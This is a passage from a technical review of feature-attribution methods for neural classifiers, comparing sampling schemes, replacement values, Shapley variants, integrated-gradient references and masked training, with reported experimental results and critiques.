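The matrix $V$ describes the remaining uncertainty. It shrinks as masks accumulate, which narrows the intervals. If the intervals for two regions overlap heavily, their relative ranking is not very reliable.

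The "error" term treats every departure from a straight line as random noise, although the network always gives the same output for the same mask. In the max example, with 10,000 random masks and a weak starting assumption, the 95% interval for each slope of the unweighted fit runs from about 0.49 to 0.51. The fit is still off by 0.25 for every mask. A narrow interval means that we know the best linear fit precisely, but that fit may be poor.

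BayLIME, from the same year, uses prior knowledge about the scores to make them vary less between runs. Such a prior can make runs agree by pulling them all towards the same values, even if those values are wrong. BayLIME made little difference in the tests by Chugh and colleagues, where its overlap between runs was within 0.04 of LIME's on every dataset.

### Choosing the most informative perturbations

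Chugh and colleagues use the same Bayesian surrogate to decide which perturbations to try. Their method, EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), works as follows:

1. Run the network on 10 random perturbations and fit the surrogate.
2. Generate 1,000 candidate perturbations near the input, without running the network on them.
3. Give each candidate the value $\pi(z)\, z^{\top} V z$.
4. Run the network on the 10 candidates with the highest values, refit the surrogate, and repeat from step 2 until the total reaches 500.

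Chugh and colleagues show that EAGLE's rule picks the candidate $z$ with the largest expected information gain, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \pi(z)\, z^{\top} V z)$. The term $z^{\top} V z$ is large when the candidate involves features whose scores are still uncertain, and $\pi(z)$ is large when the candidate is close to the original. BayesLIME also selects uncertain candidates, but its rule leaves out $\pi(z)$.

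EAGLE's overlap between runs was 0.78 to 0.86, higher than LIME's on all six datasets and the highest of nine methods on four of them. It needed 22% to 38% fewer perturbations than BayesLIME to reduce the uncertainty in $V$ by the same amount. But choosing samples doesn't always make explanations more stable. UnRAvEL, which selects perturbations by a different rule, had an overlap of only 0.10 on ImageNet.

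EAGLE's rule doesn't use the network's outputs, because $V$ depends only on the masks and their weights. Given the same input and candidates, it would choose the same perturbations for any network, so it can't detect an interaction between two features and choose more perturbations to test it. The uncertainty comparison with BayesLIME doesn't use the outputs either, and it measures almost exactly the quantity EAGLE is designed to reduce.

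The theory behind EAGLE also assumes that the outputs are a linear function plus random noise. Under that assumption, the number of perturbations needed grows with the number of features and with the inverse square of the desired error. Choosing perturbations better reduces the number needed without changing how it grows, so halving the error still takes about four times as many.

The main experiments test stability, uncertainty and speed, not faithfulness. EAGLE could improve faithfulness by bringing the scores closer to the best linear fit, but more random samples would do that too. On the criminal records data, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds per explanation, BayesLIME 14.6 and LIME 0.11, all with 500 perturbations. At that rate, LIME could use about 36,000 perturbations in the time EAGLE takes to use 500. EAGLE makes more sense when each run of the network is slow or expensive.

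### Keeping the network's confidence the same

The Metropolis-Hastings explainer changes the goal of the explanation as well as the sampling. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score*, from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, introduces it to find parts of an image that reproduce the network's original confidence. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a dog and a cat, but 0.9 when the cat is hidden. An explanation containing only the dog would score higher on sufficiency because it gives the higher output. The new method instead tends to keep enough of the cat for the probability to stay near 0.6.

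The algorithm starts with a random mask made of 8-by-8 cells and flips some of the cells to produce a candidate. It measures the distance between the network's outputs for the masked and original images, which is $\delta_i$ for the current mask and $\delta_j$ for the candidate. It then accepts the candidate with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-\delta_j}\, Q(j,i)}{e^{-\delta_i}\, Q(i,j)}\right),$$

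but only if $\delta_j$ is below 0.1. Here $Q(i,j)$ is the probability of proposing mask $j$ from mask $i$. After 4,000 steps, the algorithm adds up the accepted masks, weighting each by the probability it gave the class.

Most of the selection comes from the cut-off, because the exponential factors of any two masks that pass it differ by at most 11%. The published algorithm also counts each accepted mask only once, whereas standard Metropolis-Hastings sampling counts the current mask again whenever it rejects a candidate. The algorithm's average may therefore not converge to the mean of the distribution that the acceptance rule is designed to produce, however many steps it takes.

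On bird photographs with ResNet-50, the gap between the new and original probabilities was 0.134 for the method's explanation and 0.233 for RISE. Across two datasets and five networks, the gap was smaller than RISE's in nine of ten cases and equal in the other. This is a gain in faithfulness by one definition, but the method selects masks for nearly the same property that the test measures.

The gain didn't carry over to deletion and insertion. On ImageNet, RISE did better on both for four of the five networks. For ResNet-50, RISE's deletion area was 0.085 against 0.107, and its insertion area was 0.755 against 0.700. Loosening the cut-off improved these two scores but widened the confidence gap. Running more steps had less effect. After the first 1,000, the gap hardly changed, while deletion and insertion improved slowly. The method is also slow because each mask depends on the one before.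 *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* gives an average of 62 seconds per image, compared with 4 seconds for RISE when it processes 100 masks at a time.

*Less is More* (2025) reports that searching over sets of regions improved deletion scores by an average of 39.6% and insertion scores by an average of 36.3% across eight large models.

### Discounting images that look unusual

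Qiu and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of out-of-distribution images. They trained a second network to rate how ordinary each masked image looks. The rating $s$, which they call an inlier score, is 0 for a fully grey image and 1 for the original. Their versions of RISE and occlusion, called RISE+ and Occlusion+, multiply the output for each masked image by its rating:

$$\text{RISE+} = \sum_j f(x_j)\, s_j\, M_j, \qquad \text{Occlusion+}_j = f(x) - f(x_j)\, s_j,$$

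where $M_j$ is a mask and $x_j$ the resulting image. LIME+ changes the outputs in the same way before fitting its surrogate.

This correction differs from giving unusual images less weight, because it can give a patch a nonzero score even when covering the patch doesn't change the network's output. Suppose the probability stays at 0.9 when a patch is covered, but the resulting image looks odd and gets a rating of 0.7. Ordinary occlusion gives the patch a score of 0. Occlusion+ gives it $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.27$, which reflects the second network's rating of the image. Likewise, if the output is the same for every mask, the RISE+ map depends only on the ratings and the masks.

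The table shows deletion areas on ImageNet and on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Lower is better.

| Dataset and network | RISE | RISE+ | Occlusion | Occlusion+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.152 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.183 | 0.251 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.159 |

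The correction made the result worse in five of the eight comparisons, and two of the three improvements were tiny. RISE+ helped more on the ImageNet photographs for which RISE had just reproduced its average mask. For ResNet-50, the deletion area on these photographs fell from 0.411 to 0.354. The second network was trained on the same kind of photographs as the first, so it may well have picked out objects that the first network also used.

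Qiu and colleagues also propose a new test, Deletion+, which multiplies the outputs during deletion by the same ratings. Both methods scored better on this test in every comparison, by up to 31% for RISE+. This is weak evidence because the explanation and the test both use the second network. In a separate study, 39 people preferred the corrected maps, which supports their plausibility more than their faithfulness.

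### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, the average of the gradients for noisy copies of an image, in 2017. To see what it converges on, define a smoothed model $f_\sigma$ whose output is the average of $f$ over noisy inputs. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x + \varepsilon)\bigr], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 \mathrm{I}),$$

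$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k).$$

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of the smoothed model. With more copies, the random error shrinks, again in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, according to a result cited in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025). More copies don't bring the estimate closer to the gradient of the original model.

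For the max function at $(1, 0.9)$, the plain gradient is $(1, 0)$ because only the larger feature affects the output. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the second feature is sometimes larger, and SmoothGrad converges on $(0.76, 0.24)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it converges on $(0.56, 0.44)$. The noise level has the same role as LIME's neighbourhood width.

Whether smoothing makes the explanation less faithful depends on the size of the input change. Let $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$, a line with a small, rapid oscillation. At $x = 0$, the gradient is 11, while SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.05$ gives almost exactly 1. If $x$ increases by 0.001, the output rises by 0.011, as the gradient predicts. If $x$ increases by 0.1, the output rises by 0.046, which is much closer to SmoothGrad's prediction of 0.1 than to the gradient's prediction of 1.1.

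Researchers disagree about whether the grain in a real gradient map is like this ripple. Bacha and George say it is unclear whether the grain encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) suggests that averages over a neighbourhood may show meaningful directions more clearly than the gradient at a single point. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that the grain reflects the network's reliance on fine detail, and that smoothing hides that reliance.

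One study measured the average spatial frequency of each map, which is higher for grainier maps, and treated the change from the plain gradient's map as a sign of lost faithfulness. For a simple convolutional network with the usual ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 in the study's units. The change was much smaller for ResNet-50, from 0.263 to 0.247, and negligible for a vision transformer. How much faithfulness is lost to smoothing therefore seems to depend heavily on the network.

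This measure defines the plain gradient as perfectly faithful, so it can't show whether a smoothed map is better at predicting larger changes. It also compares only the overall graininess of two maps, so a map could highlight entirely different regions from the gradient and still show no loss of faithfulness.

In SmoothGrad's squared form, a pixel's score equals the square of its SmoothGrad score plus its VarGrad score, the variance of the gradients. The three scores can rank pixels very differently:

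| Gradient for one pixel across the noisy copies | SmoothGrad | Squared form | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 in half of the copies, −3 in the rest | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Neither variant estimates the gradient of the smoothed model or shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Sarpong and Commey describe VarGrad as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable, but a feature can matter even if its gradient is stable. For the linear model $x_1 + 3x_2$, the gradient never changes, so VarGrad gives both features a score of zero even though the output depends on both. Yet VarGrad and the squared form were the best methods in ROAR, so a method can do well on that test even if its scores don't measure contributions to the output.

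## Do more realistic replacements help?

Drawing more samples can't correct a misleading replacement value, so researchers have also tried replacing removed features with plausible content. For photographs, they usually use an inpainter, a generative network that fills holes in a picture to match their surroundings. If an explanation method removes a bird from a branch, the inpainter fills the gap with leaves and sky, while a simpler method would leave a bird-shaped grey patch.

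### Filling the hole with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give examples of problems caused by replacing parts of an image with grey. A network classified a photograph as "freight car" with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, but greying out the background and not the car lowered it to 0.003. They also ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 greyed copies of each. For about a fifth of the copies, the network's top answer was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), whatever the photograph showed.

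They then added the same inpainter to three methods: occlusion with a sliding square, LIME, and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask. The table shows deletion areas (lower is better) for 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a dataset of scenes.

| Method | ImageNet, simple replacement | ImageNet, inpainting | Places365, simple replacement | Places365, inpainting |
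|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.256 | 0.194 |
| LIME | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| Deletion mask | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.187 |

Inpainting helped in all six comparisons. The deletion test set pixels to zero, much as ordinary occlusion and LIME do, so it should have favoured the ordinary versions. This result is therefore better evidence than most improvements in deletion scores. With inpainting, LIME's maps also varied less between runs on average, although ordinary LIME was steadier on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

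An unrealistic replacement can remove more evidence than a realistic one. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier named the bird correctly in 92.3% of the originals. It still did so in 26.4% of the pictures with a blurred bird, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise, which looks nothing like a real background.

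Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, had earlier used an inpainter to search for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the network's answer. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel $u$ a probability $\theta_u$ of being kept. It draws masks $z$ from these probabilities, asks the inpainter for content $\hat x$ that fits the kept pixels, and adjusts the probabilities to minimise

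$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \theta}\Bigl[-s\bigl(z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat x\bigr) + \lambda \sum_u z_u\Bigr],$$

where $s$ is the log-odds of the class and $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping a pixel. The final probabilities are the attribution. One image takes about a minute.

To test the maps, Chang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarged the crop and ran the network on it. Small boxes that keep the class probability high get lower scores, which are better. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, FIDO scored −0.021 with the inpainter, 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with the mean colour. Boxes that people had drawn around the objects scored 0.392. But with the inpainter, FIDO was the worst of its six versions at locating the object, missing it 57.0% of the time. These misses may not be faults in the map. On a photograph of a tench, for example,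 the map highlighted the net around the fish, which the network may well have used.

An inpainter can also put back the evidence the method is trying to remove. FIDO often keeps part of the object and has the inpainter fill in the background. Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 bird photographs with the same inpainter, which painted feathers and beaks into the background. A few kept pixels can then seem sufficient because the inpainter has added more bird. (The cropping test avoids this problem, since it uses only original pixels.) Agarwal and Nguyen therefore remove the object instead. Chang and colleagues had tried that too, but it produced more artefacts. They suspect this is because there are many ways to push the network towards one of the 999 other classes.

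Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, argue that maps made with a ready-made inpainter reflect the inpainter more than the classifier. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative fillers constrain the search too much, and combines FIDO with a different kind of synthetic replacement.

Chang and colleagues accept that the quality of the generator limits their method, and expect the method to improve as generators do. But a better generator could make one problem worse. If it fills a hole in a bamboo forest with convincing bamboo, the score for "bamboo forest" won't fall, and the covered bamboo will seem not to have mattered. This is why Picard and colleagues rejected generated replacements for their tests. With a perfect generator, occlusion measures only what a region adds beyond what can be inferred from the rest of the picture.

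### Changing the whole picture

In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) modified LIME to generate complete, realistic variations of the input instead of removing regions. They tested this version on a network that classifies hair colour in celebrity portraits.

One of their generators, a normalizing flow, converts a portrait into a list of numbers $z$ and back without loss. POMELO mixes $z$ with a random list $z^*$ to get $(1 - \lambda)z + \lambda z^*$, with $\lambda$ averaging 0.5, and converts the mixture back into a face. Another generator, a diffusion model, turns the portrait into noise and then reconstructs it with some randomness. Either way, every region changes a little, so POMELO can't record regions as kept or removed. It instead gives each region $i$ a similarity to the original,

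$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between the old and new region}}{\text{largest possible distance}},$$

and fits LIME's linear surrogate to these values.

Ademi and colleagues scored how far the altered portraits were from the training data, using the activations of a network trained on the same portraits. A lower score means a more typical portrait.

| Images | Distance from training data |
|---|---|
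| Unaltered portraits | 413 |
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Regions filled with their own mean colour | 423 |
| Regions blurred | 496 |
| Regions greyed out | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 640 |
| Regions blacked out | 717 |

By this measure, a portrait with black patches resembles unaltered portraits less than a picture of a truck does. The black patches also made the network more likely to answer "black hair". But filling each region with its own mean colour did almost as well as the generators. It also gave far more repeatable explanations and took about 2 seconds for 1,000 samples, compared with 5 for the flow and 35 for the diffusion model.

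POMELO's maps overlapped more with human-drawn outlines of the hair, which is evidence of plausibility. The evidence on faithfulness is much weaker. Ademi and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests with black, grey, mean colour, blur and inpainting as the replacement, and methods scored best when the test used the same replacement they did. They declined to draw firm conclusions from these scores and called for measures that don't favour particular replacements.

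They also describe a case in which realism causes a problem. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, a realistic generator would change hair and eyes together, and POMELO would highlight both, even if the network looked only at the hair. Ademi and colleagues consider this useful for finding accidental correlations in the data, and say that POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together. Someone who wants to know what the network uses may see highlighting the eyes as a mistake.

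### True to the model or true to the data?

The same disagreement arises with a much simpler model. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and suppose that in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Both features have a mean of 0, and both are 1 in the input to be explained. There are two natural ways to fill in the missing features $X_{\bar S}$ when a mask keeps the features in $S$:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{real}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

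Independent replacement, $v_{\text{ind}}$, draws values for the missing features from the data without regard to the kept features. Realistic replacement, $v_{\text{real}}$, draws only values that could occur alongside the kept features.

| Features kept | Independent replacement | Realistic replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

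The two columns differ only when the mask keeps $x_2$ alone. Independent replacement then averages $x_1$ over the whole dataset, which gives 0, while realistic replacement sets $x_1$ to 1 because $x_2 = 1$. With independent replacement, restoring $x_1$ raises the output by 1 whether it comes before or after $x_2$, so the Shapley values are $(1, 0)$. With realistic replacement, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. The values are then $(0.5, 0.5)$, so $x_2$ gets half of the credit even though the model ignores it. Occlusion does even worse with realistic replacement, giving $(0, 0)$, because either feature can be filled in from the other and removing just one doesn't change the output.

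*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a version of this example to argue for independent replacement. It distinguishes the features of a real person or object from the numbers entered into a program. In the world, income and savings may rise together, but a bank clerk can change the income entry without changing the savings entry. The entries cause the program's output, so an entry's effect should be measured by setting it by hand and leaving the others as they usually are. Setting $x_2$ by hand never changes $f$. This argument does not require a theory of how income and savings affect each other.

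It also explains why Shapley values can give a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores, even though they are supposed to give zero to a feature that never changes the result. That guarantee applies to $v$, and realistic replacement makes $v$ depend on $x_2$ even though $f$ doesn't. Lundberg and Lee defined their method with realistic replacement and used independent replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right quantity, and warn against "improving" it.

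The best argument for realistic replacement uses a second model, $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, which gives the same output as $f$ for every input that can occur. Independent replacement credits only $x_1$ for $f$ and only $x_2$ for $g$, and this difference comes entirely from inputs that never occur. In a trained network, the outputs for such inputs may be accidents of training. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye et al.) shows that realistic replacement always gives the same explanation for two models that agree on all realistic data.

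They illustrate this with two networks that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The networks agree for 98.5% of people, but the second barely responds to the entry for sex. With independent replacement, the second network's score for sex is zero. With realistic replacement, it is similar to the first network's score, because other entries reveal much the same information. Anyone checking for discrimination would want to know that the networks differ in how they use sex. Unrealistic samples also make explanations easier to manipulate. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (2021) that better samplers reduce this risk.

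Frye and colleagues also built a test in which the correct explanation was known. Each data point had 20 features, normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, and an explanation counted as correct if those five features had the highest scores. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the features had little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Realistic replacement led to far fewer errors. Independent replacement did worse because it mixes features from different points, which creates new outliers.

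This is good evidence that independent replacement can hide why a point is unusual. But the correct answer in this test depends on correlations in the data, which favors a method that accounts for them. In another experiment with the same limitation, they trained 1,024 models to predict LSD use, one for each subset of ten other drugs, and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results matched the realistic Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten. Those values therefore describe which drugs are informative, much as the retraining tests do, but a particular model may rely on different ones.

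Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. For a person who has been refused a loan, they recommend independent replacement. They trained a linear model on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the independent ranking. This had to happen, because in a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$ the independent Shapley value is

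$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ is set to its mean. The experiment shows what the score means but doesn't provide separate evidence for it.

Chen and colleagues recommend realistic replacement for scientific discovery. Using measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. A sparse linear model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Realistic replacement spread the credit over the group, and its ranking found more of the 40 genes. But another kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with independent replacement. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the realistic replacement took six hours. If the goal is to learn about the data, changing the model may be easier than changing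 the explanation.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues instead that realistic values are true to both the model and the data. It proposes splitting each feature's score into its direct effect and its effect through other features. In the example, $x_2$'s entire score of 0.5 would be indirect. This seems clearly better than reporting 0.5 alone, because a reader could see that the model doesn't use $x_2$ itself.

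*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) assigns credit according to why the features are correlated. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a common cause, $x_1$ gets all the credit, $(1, 0)$, but if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they share it equally, $(0.5, 0.5)$. Analysts often lack the causal knowledge this method requires.

Realistic replacement is also hard to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this as its disadvantage and describes the debate over when to use it as ongoing. Frye and colleagues tried training a generator to fill in the missing features, and training a second network to predict the first network's output directly from the kept features. For handwritten digits, the mean squared error of the estimated outputs was 0.0448 with independent replacement, 0.0257 with the generator and 0.0121 with the second network. These errors measure how well each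 approach estimates $v_{\text{real}}$, so they can't establish whether $v_{\text{real}}$ is the right thing to estimate.

If faithfulness means describing what the model does, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument about features the model can't use. A score of 0.5 for $x_2$ is misleading unless the reader knows that it reflects correlations between features. Their argument is weaker for a large network, where independent replacement relies on the model's outputs for nonsensical inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that the two approaches agree when features are independent, and suggest describing the input by independent underlying factors, though nobody knows how to do that reliably for photographs.

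### Choosing a reference image

Integrated gradients raises the question of realism in another form, through the reference image where its path starts. A black reference gives black pixels no credit, so Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced in 2019, averages the scores over references $x'$ from the training data:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\bigr].$$

In the example with $f = x_1$, every reference has equal features, so every point on the line from it to $(1, 1)$ is realistic. The scores are still $(1, 0)$, because the gradient measures the effect of changing $x_1$ alone. A method can therefore use only realistic inputs and still not share credit between correlated features.

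Shih and colleagues generate a reference for a more specific question, such as why a network classified an image as an apple and not an orange. They train a generator to produce a realistic orange that resembles the apple as closely as possible. The explanation then omits the round shape they share and keeps the colour. The classifier being explained stays fixed while the generator is trained against it, so that the reference reflects what that classifier would label an orange.

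More recent methods use flow or diffusion models to produce both a reference and a curved path from it to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate the effects of these two changes. They write any path from reference $x_0$ to photograph $x_1$ as

$$\gamma(t) = \underbrace{(1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1}_{\text{straight line}} + \underbrace{\xi_t}_{\text{detour}}, \qquad \xi_0 = \xi_1 = 0.$$

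The scores always add up to $f(x_1) - f(x_0)$, so the reference fixes the total. A detour from the straight path can only move credit between pixels, and only if they interact in the model. For the product of two features, going straight from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ gives the scores $(0.5, 0.5)$, while changing the first feature before the second gives $(0, 1)$. Kavak and Wachinger also prove that the most efficient flow, by the standard squared-distance measure, takes no detour.

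They compared 15 methods on ImageNet, pet photographs and flower photographs, using a convolutional network and a transformer. Five of their nine measures concern faithfulness, three concern whether the map finds the object, and one checks that the map changes with the class it is meant to explain. They changed one component at a time and counted statistically significant differences:

- Straightening the path improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons for the diffusion model and worsened 3. For the flow model, it improved 10 and worsened 13.
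- Giving each photograph another photograph's reference improved 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened 7. Deletion improved in all 12 settings.
- Replacing the whole generative procedure with a straight line from one random-noise image improved 40 of 48 comparisons against the diffusion model and worsened none. Against the flow model, it improved 23 and worsened 5.
- Averaging over 16 noise references beat averaging over 16 different paths from one noise reference in 40 of 48 comparisons and lost in 1.

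Kavak and Wachinger use the name Expected Gaussian integrated gradients for the average over noise references. Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and network, it ranked first on seven measures and second on the other two.

| Reference and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Training photographs, straight (Expected Gradients) | 0.174 | 0.372 |
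| Diffusion model, curved | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Flow model, curved | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One noise image, straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One noise image, average of 16 paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| 16 noise images, straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Random noise did better than real photographs and generated paths, even though it looks nothing like a photograph. The comparison with one noise image is the fairest, since averaging over 16 takes 16 times as many gradients. With one image, noise was only slightly better than the flow model, and it was worse than Expected Gradients on insertion. Much of the final advantage therefore comes from averaging, which Kavak and Wachinger didn't try with the generated references.

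They also examined DiffIG, which steers its paths using a network trained to predict the difference between insertion and deletion scores. In the DiffIG paper's results, the method still reached 96% to 99% of the best score with the steering switched off.

The evidence against curved generative paths looks strong, but the evidence for noise as a reference is weaker. All the tests that alter images filled the gaps with the dataset's mean colour, and the noise is centred on mid-grey, which is probably close to that colour. Noise may therefore have performed best partly because it resembled the replacement colour. A plain grey reference would have helped to check this, but none of the 15 methods used one. Kavak and Wachinger also didn't test methods that find their paths with variational autoencoders, another kind of generative model. They studied references and paths, not inpainting, so their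 results don't contradict the gains that Agarwal and Nguyen found with it.

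## Does training the network on perturbed inputs help?

Researchers haven't found a replacement value that is neutral for a network trained only on complete inputs. Another option is to train the network on inputs masked with a simple replacement, such as a mask token or a black patch. Masked inputs are then no longer out-of-distribution, because the network has learned how to respond to them. ROAR also retrains networks on altered images, but it uses them only for testing, whereas here the network trained on masked inputs makes the predictions.

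### What masked training changes

In 2021, Hase and colleagues made the main argument for training on perturbed inputs. People expect an attribution to reflect what the network learned from its data. But if the training data contained no masks, the network's response to a mask depends largely on its random starting weights and on technical settings that nobody intended to affect the explanation. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to predict the sentiment of single words. Explaining its prediction for a word by masking requires comparing it with the prediction for a lone mask token, which was never in the training data.

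Two networks that behave identically on all real data can get very different Shapley values if training doesn't determine their outputs on masked inputs. For example, suppose two on-off features are always equal in the data, and the label is 1 when they are on. A network learns to use only $x_1$. At the input $(1, 1)$ it gives the label a probability of 1, and when $x_1$ is masked it gives a probability $c$ that training didn't determine. The Shapley values are then $1 - c$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. If $c$ is 0.9 after one training run and 0.2 after another, the score of $x_1$ is 0.1 for the first network and 0.8 for the second.

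Masked training determines $c$. It hides random features, keeps the original label and minimises the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. For an input with only the features $x_S$ visible, the output that minimises the expected loss is

$$f_y(x_S) = P(y \mid x_S),$$

which is the probability of the label given what is still visible. If half of the labels are 1, the output with both features masked becomes 0.5. The network also learns to use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is hidden, so either feature alone gives an output of 1. The Shapley values are now 0.25 and 0.25, whatever the starting weights.

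Masked training has therefore removed an accidental effect from the explanation, but it has also changed what the network does. The network has learned to use $x_2$ as a backup, so giving $x_2$ credit is now accurate. Realistic replacement would also give $x_2$ credit, even for a network that ignores $x_2$, where the credit is misleading.

### Masked training for text

Hase and colleagues tested the idea on BERT and RoBERTa, two then-standard language models. For every training text, they added a copy that had the same label but kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each condition. Adding these copies lowered BERT's accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and by 1.5 points at most.

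They also compared five ways of removing a word:

- blocking the network's attention to it
- replacing it with the mask token
- deleting it and closing the gap
- setting its list of numbers to zero
- averaging the network's predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gap.

The experiments removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell, treating a smaller fall as a sign that the altered text was less unusual for the network. For networks without masked training, blocking attention to the removed words and replacing them with the mask token worked best. Setting the numbers that represent the words to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than the best option, and averaging over suggested replacement words was often more than 10 points worse.

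The comparison was unfair to suggested words, so their result is not strong evidence against realistic replacements. For the other four options, the network's answer was a majority vote over ten random masks of the same text, and most words are usually visible in at least one of the ten. For suggested words, the team used only one mask because the method is slow.

Masked training raised accuracy on the altered texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the four replacement values tested, so the choice of value matters much less once the network has learned what the replacement means.

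### Why did the scores get worse?

The team then compared explanation methods, allowing each about 1,000 forward or backward passes through the network per explanation. The simplest was random search, which tries random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. The table shows its results for BERT in percentage points of probability. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

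| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
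| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |

Masked training made comprehensiveness worse on all six datasets and sufficiency worse on five, though some of the changes in sufficiency were small. Hase and colleagues consider the worse scores more trustworthy. A sufficiency of −1.54 on SNLI means that the network was, on average, slightly more confident when it saw only the selected words than when it saw the full text. At the strictest setting, the selection contained about two words out of 25, which are rarely enough to tell whether one sentence follows from another. A network that wasn't trained on fragments will be extremely confident about some of them by chance, and a search through hundreds of selections will find those. Masked training makes the network less confident about fragments, so the search finds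 fewer of these cases.

This explanation is convincing for sufficiency on SNLI, but some of the fall in comprehensiveness may be a real change in the network rather than the removal of a measurement error. In the two-feature example, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by $1 - c$ before masked training but does not change it afterwards, because the network has learned to use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is missing. The argument about random seeds would have more direct support if explanations of networks with different seeds agreed more after masked training, but the main results compare scores instead.

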